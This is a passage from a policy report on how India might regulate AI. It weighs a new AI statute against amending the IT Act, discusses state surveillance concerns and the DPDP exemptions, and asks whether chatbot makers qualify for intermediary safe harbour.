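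The committee instead proposed making some voluntary measures compulsory as the industry matures, and expected sector regulators to enforce them. That would work for a bank or an insurer, but a company that builds a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a single sector, and the committee noted that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies. It also advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". That is sensible for common harms such as fraud, where evidence builds up quickly, but evidence of the risk of a rare and severe accident might not appear until one happens.

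These omissions do not by themselves justify a comprehensive AI code. Parliament could add a few sections to the IT Act requiring tests of the most capable models and reports of serious incidents, as long as it also named an authority to receive the results and act on them.

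## The case for a new statute

Parliament would have to create any duty to test AI models, because MeitY can make rules only to carry out the IT Act, which contains no such duty. Supporters of a new statute expect this limit to keep restricting India's efforts to regulate AI. They also argue that voluntary guidelines bind nobody, and that binding duties are spread across so many laws that victims and companies struggle to find them.

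### The limits of rules and guidelines

Some officials seem to have worried about the limits of the IT Act while their ministry still said existing laws were enough. *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act* (Raj, 2025) reported on 3 November 2025, citing official sources, that MeitY would finish its rules on deepfakes and then bring a full AI bill to Parliament "to avoid possible legal challenges". Two days later the ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines, which found no need for a separate law. Raj's sources may have been describing a plan that ministers had not approved, or one that colleagues opposed. Carnegie India (2024) had already said that differing views within the establishment explained the government's fragmented approach to AI.

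A legal challenge would probably focus on whom the rules cover. According to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the February 2026 rules on synthetic content created India's first binding duties specific to AI, but they apply only to intermediaries. A company that sells an image generator could argue that it is not an intermediary because it makes content rather than carrying it for someone else. If a court agreed, MeitY could not solve the problem by redrafting the rules, because the Act defines "intermediary".

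The ministry has also used its existing powers in ways Parliament may not have intended. Nadkarni reports that after the ministry asked WhatsApp to hold back usernames, people questioned whether it was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch. A statute could give the government such a power explicitly, and set out when it applies and how a company can appeal.

*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites the Global Index on Responsible AI's finding that most countries of the Global South have only soft law on AI, such as voluntary guidelines. Soft law can set a direction, but it cannot give people enforceable rights. Companies that follow the guidelines also bear costs that their competitors can legally avoid by ignoring them.

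Pattanaik's main complaint about the rules under the IT Act is that a single ministry issues them and Parliament never votes on them, so they are as easy to reverse as to issue. The article's example is from March 2024, when MeitY told AI companies to get its permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry objected. This was an advisory, not a binding rule, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes, but MeitY could also undo the February 2026 rules by notification. Whether easy reversal is a fault depends on the rule. Most of the industry thought the permission requirement was a mistake, and if it had been in an Act, companies would have had to comply with it for much longer.

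One argument for a new statute is that duties are scattered across existing laws. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Indian law as dealing with AI mainly by extending established principles from consumer, IT and criminal law. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake investment advertisement might go to the police under the criminal code and the IT Act, to the platform under the IT Rules and, from May 2027, to the Data Protection Board. *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar in March 2026, lists the IT Act and the new criminal code among the laws that apply to AI's risks. Its introduction calls it "necessary to enact laws", though this may refer only to the laws it lists.

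The argument that duties are scattered across statutes is the weakest of the three. Many ordinary activities fall under several statutes, and a new AI Act would add another unless Parliament also repealed or merged some of the old ones. The stronger complaint is that for some harms, the existing statutes don't identify who is responsible.

### What Parliament's IT committee asked for

Parliament's standing committees, made up of members of both Houses, examine the work of particular ministries by questioning officials, and make recommendations that the government can reject. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology spent more than a year on AI and presented its 27th report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, on 30 March 2026. People who want a new law can cite the report, but it supports their case less than they might hope.

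The committee held five hearings between 9 January 2025 and 27 January 2026. MeitY officials attended all of them. Officials responsible for renewable energy, banking and tax joined them in March 2025, and those for home affairs, defence and power in June. Officials for telecoms, tourism, culture, law, farming and sport attended on 5 January 2026, and those for civil aviation, company affairs, tax, personnel and criminal investigation attended the last hearing. At the first four hearings, the only witnesses from outside government came from the software industry association Nasscom and the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services.

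The four hearings were much better suited to finding out how ministries use AI than whether India needs a law. No consumer group or independent academic appeared. The Department of Legal Affairs might have had a view on legislation, but according to the minutes its officials discussed their own uses of AI, including a tool that assesses advocates by how many cases they win.

On regulation, the committee mostly recorded what the ministries told it. It repeated, without disputing, MeitY's position that the IT Act is technology-neutral. It then urged the ministry to speed up its draft rules on synthetic content, although those rules had already taken effect on 20 February, five weeks before the committee adopted its report.

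The committee also asked the Home Ministry whether existing laws could cope with AI and, if not, what new ones the government planned. The ministry replied that the legal framework was "gradually evolving" and listed the IT Act, the three criminal laws of 2023 and the DPDP Act. It added that the government was drafting a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act and deal with emerging issues of AI. The committee hoped that Parliament would pass it soon. The ministry's reply was probably out of date as well. Its officials had appeared before the committee in June 2025, and Singh reported that the Digital India Act was stalled by that December.

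The committee asked ministers to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against AI misuse, and to look into age restrictions for certain platforms. It observed that several countries had already passed binding laws against such misuse. The recommendation on legislation is in the last of the report's 29 paragraphs of findings, after advice on scholarships, university research and data centres. The *Standing Committee Report Summary* from PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that follows Parliament's work, describes the recommendation in nearly the same words.

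The committee asked the government to look into comprehensive legislation, but it did not call for a separate AI law. The Digital India Act, which the committee had just said it hoped to see passed, would also count as comprehensive legislation. The recommendation is about misuse such as financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, with women and children most in need of protection. A law against such misuse could punish fraudsters more heavily without placing any duty on the company that built the model.

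The best evidence for a new law in the committee's report comes from the Agriculture Ministry, but the committee did not connect it to its recommendation. The ministry told the MPs that many farmers hesitate to use AI, partly because it is unclear who is liable for a lost crop if a system gives bad advice, such as the wrong dose of fertiliser. A farmer who loses a crop this way is not the victim of a crime and may have no contract with the company that trained the model. A voluntary guideline can encourage that company to set up a complaints desk, but it cannot give the farmer a right to compensation. A court might decide who is liable from general legal principles, though few farmers could afford to bring the test case.

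### The AIGEG and the ministry's plans

The government was considering a law for AI companies before Vaishnaw's June interview. On 29 April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) cited senior officials who said the new AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) would probably push for a unified legal framework. It would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official said rules already existed for internet companies but AI presented "a different set of challenges".

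The AIGEG coordinates AI policy across ministries, much as MeitY's Guidelines had proposed. It takes advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee with members from industry and the Indian Institutes of Technology. The group can help ministries agree on what a law should contain, which is useful if they differ as Carnegie India says.

The officials Aryan cites are unnamed, and a "legal framework" could equally mean rules or an Act. They also expected the group to steer most AI funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months, and to plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI might replace. The group would therefore promote AI companies while considering how to restrain them, as MeitY already does.

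By July the ministry seemed to favour a separate statute. The Indian Express reported on 22 July that MeitY was looking at a standalone law and did not want to put all the new provisions under the IT Act, according to a summary by Anantam IAS, a site for civil service candidates. MeitY had reportedly asked its cyber laws division to find the gaps in the IT Act and its rules. Officials were considering four subjects:

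- how far an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, may act without a person's approval
- whether someone must consent before others use a synthetic version of their face or voice
- who is liable when a model causes harm
- regulatory sandboxes for high-impact uses of AI.

*AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes*, from SuperKalam, another exam-preparation site, adds that two legal experts were each drafting a liability framework for AI models. Asking for two versions suggests that the ministry had not decided its position on liability, the issue that would matter most to the farmer with the ruined crop.

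This list is more specific than anything Vaishnaw said in public in October. It adds agents, which are not among his reported themes, and leaves out skilling, which is. MeitY's consultation paper was still late on 6 December, Hindustan Times reported, and even the choice between a separate law and a new IT Act remained open.

### The Digital India Act and its rivals

The government has considered rewriting the IT Act for much longer than it has considered a separate AI law. In 2023, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, which, according to Carnegie India, included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". In its *Science & Technology Policy Brief*, written late that year, PRS Legislative Research expected the Act to regulate AI "to some extent".

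Vaishnaw once told the Economic Times, in an interview summarised by Indian Printer and Publisher, that an AI law could be independent legislation or part of the Digital India Bill. The law he had in mind then was mainly about sharing money between AI companies and the news publishers and creators whose work they use. That subject was missing from his reported themes in October 2026, so he has meant quite different things by "an AI law" at different times.

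Two other proposals cover some of the same ground. In August 2025 the Standing Committee on Home Affairs, a different parliamentary committee, called for a cybercrime law. It had found that the existing law was spread across several statutes, which made work harder for police and courts. The new law would define cyber offences, set strong penalties and deal with emerging technologies, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. In February 2026, Vaishnaw told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that India had to "create a new legal framework for cybersecurity", Deccan Herald reported, but he gave no details. Less than four months later, he told PTI that India needed a new law for AI.

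India could therefore end up with an AI Act, a Digital India Act, a cybercrime Act and a cybersecurity Act. A gang that cloned a banker's voice to get into a customer's account might break all four. If Parliament passed these laws without coordinating them, it would recreate the scattered law that the Home Affairs committee complained about.

### A separate AI law or a rewritten IT Act

A separate AI law would probably be quicker than replacing the IT Act. A replacement would require the government to settle what happens to digital signatures, hacking offences, the power to block websites, CERT-In and safe harbour, and a dispute over any of these could delay the part on AI. A separate bill could leave them unchanged. The government has proposed a replacement, the Digital India Act, but has not produced a bill in more than three years.

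But either kind of statute would need rules, and those can be delayed too. On 18 September 2025, Vaishnaw said the rules under the DPDP Act would "certainly be notified before the end of the month", according to Outlook Business' *Data protection rules to be notified by end of month, says Vaishnaw*. The government did not notify them until November. A separate AI law might also have to wait for a new regulator, unless Parliament gave the work to an existing one.

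A separate AI law makes it harder in practice to leave developers out, although Parliament can define them and give them duties in any Act. The drafters of an AI bill would have to decide early on what a company that trains a model owes to the people who use it. Drafters rewriting the IT Act would start from a text about platforms and might treat a model developer as another kind of platform. Developers abroad would be equally hard to reach under either law.

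A rewritten IT Act would overlap less with other laws than a separate AI law would, because it would replace the old Act and could absorb the rules on synthetic content. A separate law would leave both in place. If it included the consent rule that officials were considering in July, one Act would govern whether a person may make a deepfake of an actor, while rules under another would govern how to label it and when a platform must remove it. The drafters could specify which law prevails or move all the deepfake provisions into one law. Either a rewritten IT Act or a separate law would also overlap with the DPDP Act and with the powers of regulators such as SEBI and the Reserve Bank.

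An AI law could go out of date because it has to define AI, and a definition that fits the systems of 2027 may not fit those of 2032. The IT Act's general provisions have lasted better than those written for the technology of the time. Its long provisions on digital signatures are of little help with AI, but its offence of cheating by personation still works for voice clones. An AI law built around responsibility for harm would probably last better than one built around the autonomy of agents, which few people would have thought to regulate when MeitY published its blueprint in 2023.

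Drafters can also keep an Act short and leave the details to rules, but this would revive Pattanaik's objection that a single ministry makes the rules without a vote. A new Act could partly address that objection by limiting the ministry's rule-making power and requiring it to consult and publish its reasons before making rules, and these clauses might matter more than the definition of AI.

A separate law therefore looks quicker to pass and somewhat better for regulating developers, while a rewritten IT Act looks better for avoiding overlap. The speed advantage depends on keeping the bill narrow. An AI bill that also covered copyright, children's safety, jobs and cybercrime could take as long as the Digital India Act.

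### The reply: amend the laws India has

People who think amendments would be enough can accept much of the argument about rules. If MeitY cannot reach developers through rules, Parliament can amend the IT Act so that it can, and the amendment would have the same force as a new law. In November 2025, MeitY's guidelines committee recommended amending the Act. This approach has worked before, as India did not need a separate Internet Act after the 2008 amendment.

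The Home Affairs committee's report supports both amending existing law and passing a new one. The committee proposed a cybercrime law, but it also proposed specific changes to the IT Act, including harsher penalties and a duty on intermediaries to compensate victims harmed by their failure to act. A short bill could make those changes. Supporters of amendment can also cite Krishnan's view that existing law had been adequate up to July 2026, though by then he was arguing for a fresh look.

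Amendments also carry less risk. The existing consumer commissions could hear complaints under a clause added to the Consumer Protection Act, so there would be no need to set up and staff a new body. Courts already know how to read the rest of the Act. If the clause turned out badly, Parliament could repeal it without dismantling a scheme of AI regulation.

The weakness of this plan is that the laws that need changing belong to different ministries. MeitY handles the IT Act and the DPDP Act, the commerce ministry handles copyright, and other departments handle consumer protection and medical testing. Each would have to draft its own bill and find time for it in Parliament. A ministry that sees AI as a minor part of its work has little reason to hurry, and none of the bills might cover the farmer's claim for a lost crop.

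However, one bill can create new duties for AI developers and, in its closing schedules, amend the older statutes that need it, so Parliament does not have to choose between a new Act and amendments. It did both with the IT Act in 2000.

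## The case that a law must also limit the state

The debate over a new AI law is mostly about what it should require of companies. India's digital rights groups also fear that ministers would use such a law to gain more control over online speech while leaving the government's own AI unregulated.

These groups do not oppose an AI law as such. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a campaign group in Delhi, wrote in The Wire that during consultations on the AI Governance Guidelines it had asked for binding duties for high-risk AI and stronger protections against surveillance and discrimination. In February 2026, IFF and a Washington think tank, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), published a report on AI and minorities that described the government's use of AI as "expanding and unregulated".

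### Advisories that platforms would have to obey

The groups' best evidence about speech is a draft amendment to the IT Rules that MeitY published on 30 March 2026. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that until then no rule had tied advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) sets out a proposed rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, clarification, code of practice or guideline from the ministry about their duties under the IT Rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence, and a platform that ignored an advisory could lose safe harbour.

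The draft does limit advisories by requiring each one to name its legal basis, specify who must do what, and be consistent with the IT Act and the rules. But it would also make following them a condition of legal protection. That is hard to reconcile with MeitY's description of the changes as "clarificatory and procedural in nature", as is the ministry's stated aim of strengthening the "enforceability of Ministry directions".

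SFLC.in, a legal services non-profit, argues in *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) that draft rule 3(4) would let MeitY make law without Parliament. The government must lay rules before both Houses, but not advisories. SFLC.in gives the example of MeitY's March 2024 advisory on AI models. A similar advisory could bind platforms if MeitY issued it after the rule took effect. If the rule had been in force in March 2024, a platform that ignored the advisory's short-lived permission requirement might have had to persuade a court that the requirement went beyond the Act.

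Parliament would lose little real control, because rules already take effect without a vote. The greater loss may be public notice, since the government publishes rules in the Gazette, while the draft requires only that an advisory be in writing. SFLC.in points out that MeitY would not have to consult anyone or notify the public. It recalls that when the telecommunications department recently issued orders on pre-installing a government app and on tying accounts to SIM cards, it sent them directly to companies, and people found out from reporters and online creators.

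SFLC.in also relies on *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 judgment in which the Supreme Court struck down section 66A. The court held that a platform has to act on unlawful content once it knows of a court order or a government notification, and an advisory is neither. SFLC.in is less convincing when it says safe harbour is not a conditional privilege, since section 79 makes it depend on due diligence. A court would have to decide whether the ministry can keep adding to those conditions by letter.

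During protests in October 2026, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). A platform can now leave up a protester's post that it considers fair comment. If the rule made its safe harbour depend on following the advisory, its lawyers would probably tell it to remove the post. SFLC.in calls this "censorship by proxy" and expects the three-hour takedown limit to make it worse, because platforms would have little time to check whether a post was lawful.

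Binding advisories could also help users. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in early December MeitY advised platforms to share government takedown notices with the people whose posts they affect. The advisory leaves out blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which the government issues on grounds such as national security and public order. Rule 3(4) could have made platforms follow the advisory. But MeitY could do the same by amending the rules, which would give users a published right instead of one the ministry could withdraw in another letter.

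### Users' posts about the news

The March draft would also extend government oversight of news publishers to ordinary people who post news. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a committee of officials currently hears complaints under a code of ethics, and that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting can order a publisher to block or change content, immediately in an emergency. The draft would apply these powers to platforms and to news posted by "users who are not publishers". The committee could also take up matters referred by a ministry without waiting for a complaint, and Vaishnaw heads both ministries involved.

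The IT Rules define news broadly to include "newly received or noteworthy content, including analysis", especially about recent political, economic or cultural events. Someone who films a flooded street and blames the city council would probably be covered. The draft would let officials consider blocking the video under a procedure designed for news organisations, though it would not make the video illegal.

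IFF called the draft a "dangerous expansion of executive power over online speech", according to The Wire's *Govt Proposes IT Rules Amendment to Block News Content on Social Media* (2026). Amnesty International said the draft would turn platforms into "enforcement arms of the state", according to JURIST's *Amnesty flags growing censorship risks in India’s proposed digital media framework* (2026). The Editors Guild of India and the digital publishers' group DIGIPUB asked the government to withdraw the draft unconditionally, Nadkarni reports.

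Very little of this is about AI, but it suggests how the government might use a broad power to make rules under an AI law.

The draft does not appear to have become law. MeitY extended the consultation twice and closed it on 7 May. An unnamed official then said that the ministry had reviewed between 4,000 and 7,000 emails and would issue final rules by the end of May, with the clause on users' posts intact, according to ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026). Outsiders will not be able to compare any final rules with the comments, because MeitY promised not to disclose the comments. AZB & Partners still listed the rules as a draft on 1 July. In August an official said the ministry might issue the clause on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), but no report of this had appeared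 by early December.

### Police databases and weapons research

The groups also complain about the government's own use of AI. Much of the best evidence comes from what ministries told the Standing Committee that reported in March 2026. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) brought the evidence to wider attention, but its headline goes further than the committee's report.

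The Home Ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it planned a new version of the national police database, CCTNS 2.0. One planned feature would use AI for "criminal suspect profiling" and to identify repeat offenders, by taking in lists of offenders and "predicting risk scores for entities". The ministry was therefore describing scores for suspects and known offenders, not for all citizens, and the system was still under development.

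The narrower version is still worrying because another feature would link cases from different police stations to a common suspect and build a criminal profile of them. It would draw on first information reports, which police register when someone reports a serious offence. These reports record accusations, so a man whom a neighbour had falsely accused twice might look like a repeat suspect. The ministry did not explain how he would learn of the profile or correct it.

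A third feature would use past crime, local conditions, and social or cultural events to predict where crimes might happen. Police who patrol an area more heavily tend to record more crime there, and the software may then send them back. The report by IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate warns that such feedback loops reinforce officers' biases and make discrimination look scientific, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026).

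Police in India already use facial recognition. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that they used it at the AI summit in February, along with smart glasses and live video analysis run from 32 control rooms. IFF had recorded more than 120 government contracts for facial recognition by 2024.

The MPs asked the Home Ministry how it dealt with privacy when collecting data from social media. It replied that it used only public information and "hence, privacy is never violated". Its examples included names, phone numbers and profiles on dating and matrimonial sites. People who make such details public for one purpose may reasonably object if the police combine them into a file for another.

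The evidence on weapons is weaker. According to ThePrint, the Defence Ministry listed "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" among its research organisation's active research areas, without further details. This is better evidence that India is researching such weapons than that it is developing them. The ministry acknowledged that machine learning was likely to produce unintended outcomes, and said that semi-automatic control, with AI making recommendations, could be very useful. This suggests the ministry sees a continuing role for human decisions, but it could abandon that preference more easily than a legal duty.

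### The exemptions in the DPDP Act

The Home Ministry told the committee that the DPDP Act would help prevent AI-based surveillance by "state actors" as well as private platforms. The Act's exemptions make this doubtful. Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the whole Act, on grounds including the security of the state and public order. The body does not have to justify the exemption to an independent authority.

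The police may not need to be on that list. Section 17(1)(c) removes most of the Act's duties, and people's rights to see and correct their data, when someone processes the data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The duty to keep the data secure remains. CCTNS 2.0 would probably qualify for this exemption, so the falsely accused man could not use the Act to correct his profile.

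State bodies that do not qualify for these exemptions still face looser rules than companies. They can process data without fresh consent to provide benefits, licences and certain other services, and section 17(4) frees them from the duty to erase data on request.

Police need some exemption, since they can hardly ask suspects for consent, but a much narrower one could work. For example, it could delay a suspect's right to see a file until disclosure would no longer endanger the case.

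The Home Ministry also told the MPs that the Act requires "transparency in automated decision-making", but the Act contains no such duty. The nearest provision, section 8(3), requires data to be complete, accurate and consistent if someone is likely to use it to make a decision about a person, and the exemption for investigating offences removes that requirement too.

### The government's reply

The government defends the use of AI in policing partly on practical grounds. The Home Ministry told the committee that facial recognition can identify wanted people quickly and that crowd analysis can show where violence may break out. It is also exploring scores for bank accounts that fraudsters use to move stolen money, which could let banks stop a transfer before a victim loses her savings. A law that banned all scoring would prevent the use of these scores too.

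The more often these tools are wrong, the less their benefits justify using them. The ministry said facial recognition had a "relatively high degree of accuracy" but gave no figure in that answer. If a system wrongly matched one face in a thousand, scanning a crowd of 100,000 would flag about a hundred innocent people.

In April, Krishnan called the allegation that the government would remove anti-government content "a myth", according to *India Proposes Stricter IT Rules for Online News, Seeks Industry Feedback*. The official who spoke to ThePrint in May said that satire and parody would fall outside the rules, but the published March text exempts neither. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reported that the authorities had already directed platforms that year to block scores of posts critical of the government, particularly posts about Prime Minister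 Narendra Modi. Human Rights Watch is a critic of the government, but unlike Krishnan's assurance, its report is about what officials had already done.

The government can also cite safeguards in existing law. Blocking orders under section 69A must fit listed grounds and follow a procedure set out in 2009. Since November 2025, the rules on other takedown notices have included safeguards that Digital India says are meant to make removals transparent and proportionate. The April revision of the draft concerned the labelling of AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026), and AZB & Partners' summary of the revised draft still includes both contested clauses. The March text already required advisories to be in writing and to cite a legal basis.

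The strongest defence is that the courts can restrain the government under the Constitution. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that made platforms comply with a government fact-checking unit, although SFLC.in notes that an appeal is pending. The Supreme Court's privacy judgment in *Puttaswamy* also requires the state to show that its intrusions on privacy are proportionate, even when the DPDP Act exempts the body responsible. Platforms and journalists could challenge the fact-checking rules before the unit did much because the rules were public, but a person with a secret risk score may never know there is anything to challenge.

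### Clauses that would help and clauses that would hurt

A right to contest automated decisions would be the most useful protection for someone whom software had scored wrongly, as long as the law also required officials to tell people when software had influenced a decision and to have a person review that decision. If disclosure would ruin an investigation, an independent reviewer could check the file on the suspect's behalf.

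The regulator would need protection from the ministries it inspects. Under the DPDP Act, the central government appoints members of the Data Protection Board for two years and can reappoint them, which gives them a reason not to upset the government. An AI law could set longer, non-renewable terms and let a panel that included judges and opposition members choose the regulator's members. The government would also have to set up the regulator once the law passed. Digital Watch's *India AI governance faces court, privacy and cyber pressures* reports that the Kerala High Court, in a case about Digi Yatra, an airport service that uses facial recognition, had to ask the government whether the Data Protection Board had been established.

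A law could require public bodies to list the AI systems they use, test them before use and publish the error rates. IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate go further and want to ban predictive policing and facial recognition for mass surveillance. A ban would be simpler to enforce than a testing requirement, but it would need careful wording to let police keep using face matching to find a missing child.

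Other clauses would make the problem worse. If an AI Act copied the DPDP Act's exemption for state bodies, it would cover a private hospital's software but could leave out the police database. If Parliament copied rule 3(4) into the Act, it would remove the main legal objection to binding advisories, which is that the IT Act does not authorise them. A power to approve models before release might make them safer, but officials could also use it to pressure a company over its chatbot's answers on politics. Such a power would need published criteria and a quick appeal to a court.

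Changes to safe harbour carry a similar risk. The government is considering making platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Liability could make platforms more careful about what they recommend, but also quicker to demote lawful criticism. The risk would depend largely on whether a court or a ministry decided that a post was unlawful.

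A central AI law would also be constitutionally difficult to apply to the police, because policing and public order are state subjects. Parliament can legislate on criminal procedure and could set conditions for a national database such as CCTNS 2.0, but it has less room to tell a state force which cameras to buy. The Home Ministry helps states pay for police equipment, and Kerala and Andhra Pradesh included AI projects in their plans for 2025–26. The ministry could make testing and publication a condition of the grant without a new law.

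## Does the IT Act cover chatbots and the companies that build models?

The IT Act applies to AI, as the government told Parliament in July 2026, but most of its duties for online services fall only on intermediaries, and only they can claim the safe harbour in section 79. A social media platform is an intermediary for its users' posts, but it is much less clear whether an AI company is one when its chatbot writes the text. Neither Parliament nor the Supreme Court had settled the question by early December 2026.

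### The definition and the conditions

Section 2(1)(w) defines an intermediary, with respect to "any particular electronic records", as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" a record or provides any service with respect to it. Its examples include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* also counts social media sites. Because the definition refers to particular records, a company can be an intermediary for some records and not others. A newspaper's website, for example, carries comments on behalf of readers but publishes its own articles.

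Being an intermediary does not guarantee safe harbour. Section 79, which UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reproduces in its database of legislation, sets these conditions:

- The claim must concern "third party information" that the intermediary hosts or makes available.
- The intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or avoid three things: initiating the transmission, selecting who receives it, and selecting or modifying the information in it.
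- It must carry out the due diligence in the IT Rules.
- It must not have conspired in the unlawful act, or aided or induced it.
- It must quickly remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the removal condition in section 79 by limiting what counts as "actual knowledge". Under that condition, a platform loses protection only if it ignores a court order or a government notification, and only where the content is of a kind the Constitution allows the state to restrict, such as defamation. If any complaint had been enough, platforms would have had to decide for themselves whether each complaint was right. The judges compared section 79 with the blocking power in section 69A, under which officials must give reasons and follow set procedures. They observed that nothing in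 that procedure has the intermediary "applying its own mind" to what to block, according to the passage reproduced by CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law.

The reach of that judgment is now in dispute. In September 2025 a single judge of the Karnataka High Court dismissed a challenge by the social network X to Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices. *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* (Bose, 2025) reports that the judge cautioned against relying too heavily on *Shreya Singhal*. He also read the removal condition as a separate power that lets officials order blocking without using section 69A. X appealed, and *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (James, 2026) reports that the court asked the government to respond in March 2026. It is therefore unsettled, even for ordinary platforms, which notices trigger the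 removal condition.

### An uploaded video and a chatbot's answer

Suppose a user uploads a video that falsely claims a surgeon in Pune sells her patients' kidneys. Separately, a patient asks a chatbot about the surgeon, and it falsely answers that a court convicted her of selling kidneys. The surgeon wants to sue the video platform and the AI company.

| Step in the Act | The uploaded video | The chatbot's answer |
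|---|---|---|
| Does the company handle the record for someone else? | Yes, for the uploader | Yes for the patient's question, disputed for the answer |
| Is it third-party information? | Yes, the uploader made it | Doubtful, since no third party made the claim |
| Who initiates the transmission? | The uploader | Probably the patient, by asking |
| Who selects the receiver? | The uploader and viewers, unless recommendations count | The patient, who receives the reply |
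| Does the company select or modify the information? | No, if it leaves the video as it is | Probably, since its model chooses the words |
| Does it owe due diligence? | Yes | Only if it is an intermediary |
| What must it remove after an order? | The video | Unclear |

The platform has a good defence as long as it follows the IT Rules and removes the video when a court orders it to. The surgeon can still sue the uploader if she can find him.

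It is unclear whether the definition covers the chatbot's answer. The company can argue that it provides a service with respect to the answer on the patient's behalf, because the patient asked for it and nobody else would have received it. It can also point out that the Act lists search engines, which respond to questions too. The surgeon would reply that the company received the question on the patient's behalf but made the answer itself. Both readings fit the words, but the surgeon's fits the Act's examples better, since most of the listed services deal with records created by others.

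If the company qualifies as an intermediary, it still has to show that the chatbot's answer is third-party information. An explanation at the end of section 79 defines this as information that an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is circular and gives a court almost no help with text that has no human author.

The condition on selecting or modifying information is probably the hardest for the company to meet. In 2016, in a copyright case against the social network MySpace, the Delhi High Court held that software which automatically changed the format of users' uploads did not modify them in the sense of section 79. An AI company could cite the case to argue that automatic processing does not count as modification. But MySpace's software changed only the format of users' songs and videos, while a chatbot that invents a conviction produces all of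 the defamatory content. MeitY's guidelines committee had doubts about safe harbour for AI because of this condition, and the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) makes the same connection, noting that many chatbots modify users' data or generate new data.

Some answers, though, repeat what someone else has written. If the patient had pasted in a stranger's defamatory post and asked for a Marathi translation, the accusation would have come from the stranger. If the chatbot had quoted a newspaper's false report and linked to it, the company would look more like a search engine. The definition applies to each record separately, so a company could have safe harbour for the translation but not for the invented conviction, even if both appeared in the same conversation.

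The Act's removal requirement is also hard to apply to chatbots. An intermediary must remove or disable access to material on a computer it controls, which is simple for a video at a known address. But the chatbot's answer may be stored only in the patient's chat history, and deleting it there would not stop the model from repeating the claim to the next patient. The company could filter out the surgeon's name, but that would also suppress true statements about her and about anyone who shares her name. A court could still order a filter, though section 79 sets no standard for how well it would have to work.

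The platform's position is also less secure than the table suggests. Unnamed sources told Telangana Today (2026) that the government was looking into whether Meta still qualifies as an intermediary, given that its recommendation systems decide "what is shown to whom" and promote content for payment. If recommending a video counts as selecting its receiver, many large platforms could lose safe harbour for much of what they show. A court that wanted to avoid that result might read "select" narrowly, and AI companies would then rely on the same reading.

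### What the government told Manish Tewari

Manish Tewari, the Lok Sabha member for Chandigarh, asked the government whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, are intermediaries, and whether it would issue separate guidelines distinguishing systems that help people reach third-party content from those that generate content independently. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, replied in writing on 29 July 2026 that a system's status depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable provisions of the Act and rules, according to the news agency ANI's report, *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

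The IT Act's definition of an intermediary refers to particular records, so a sensible reading is that an AI company doesn't qualify for safe harbour just by running an online service, or lose it just because the service uses AI.

But Prasada did not say which functions matter, which was Tewari's question. Tewari's distinction between finding content and generating it would have been a usable test, but Prasada neither adopted nor rejected it. On the request for separate guidelines, he said the government was consulting on emerging technologies and that any legislation, if necessary, would follow the usual procedures. He also described the February 2026 rules on synthetic content at length, though they help only once someone has decided that the company is an intermediary.

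A minister's written answer does not bind a judge either. If the surgeon sued, the court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was third-party information and whether the company had selected or modified it. Nadkarni listed intermediary status among the "foundational legal questions" that the government still had to answer while promoting AI at scale.

MeitY's rules suggest that some companies offering generative tools are intermediaries. AZB & Partners explain that rule 3(3), which the ministry added in February, sets duties for intermediaries whose tools let people create synthetic audio and video. The rule would make little sense if no company offering such a tool could be an intermediary. But it is evidence only of what officials believe the Act means.

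### The case that might have settled it

The Calcutta High Court came closest to deciding ChatGPT's status. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT's search feature left out links to its site while covering its competitors. The company argued that the omission diluted its trademark and cost it money. The court refused interim relief, holding that leaving a company out is not by itself a legal injury.

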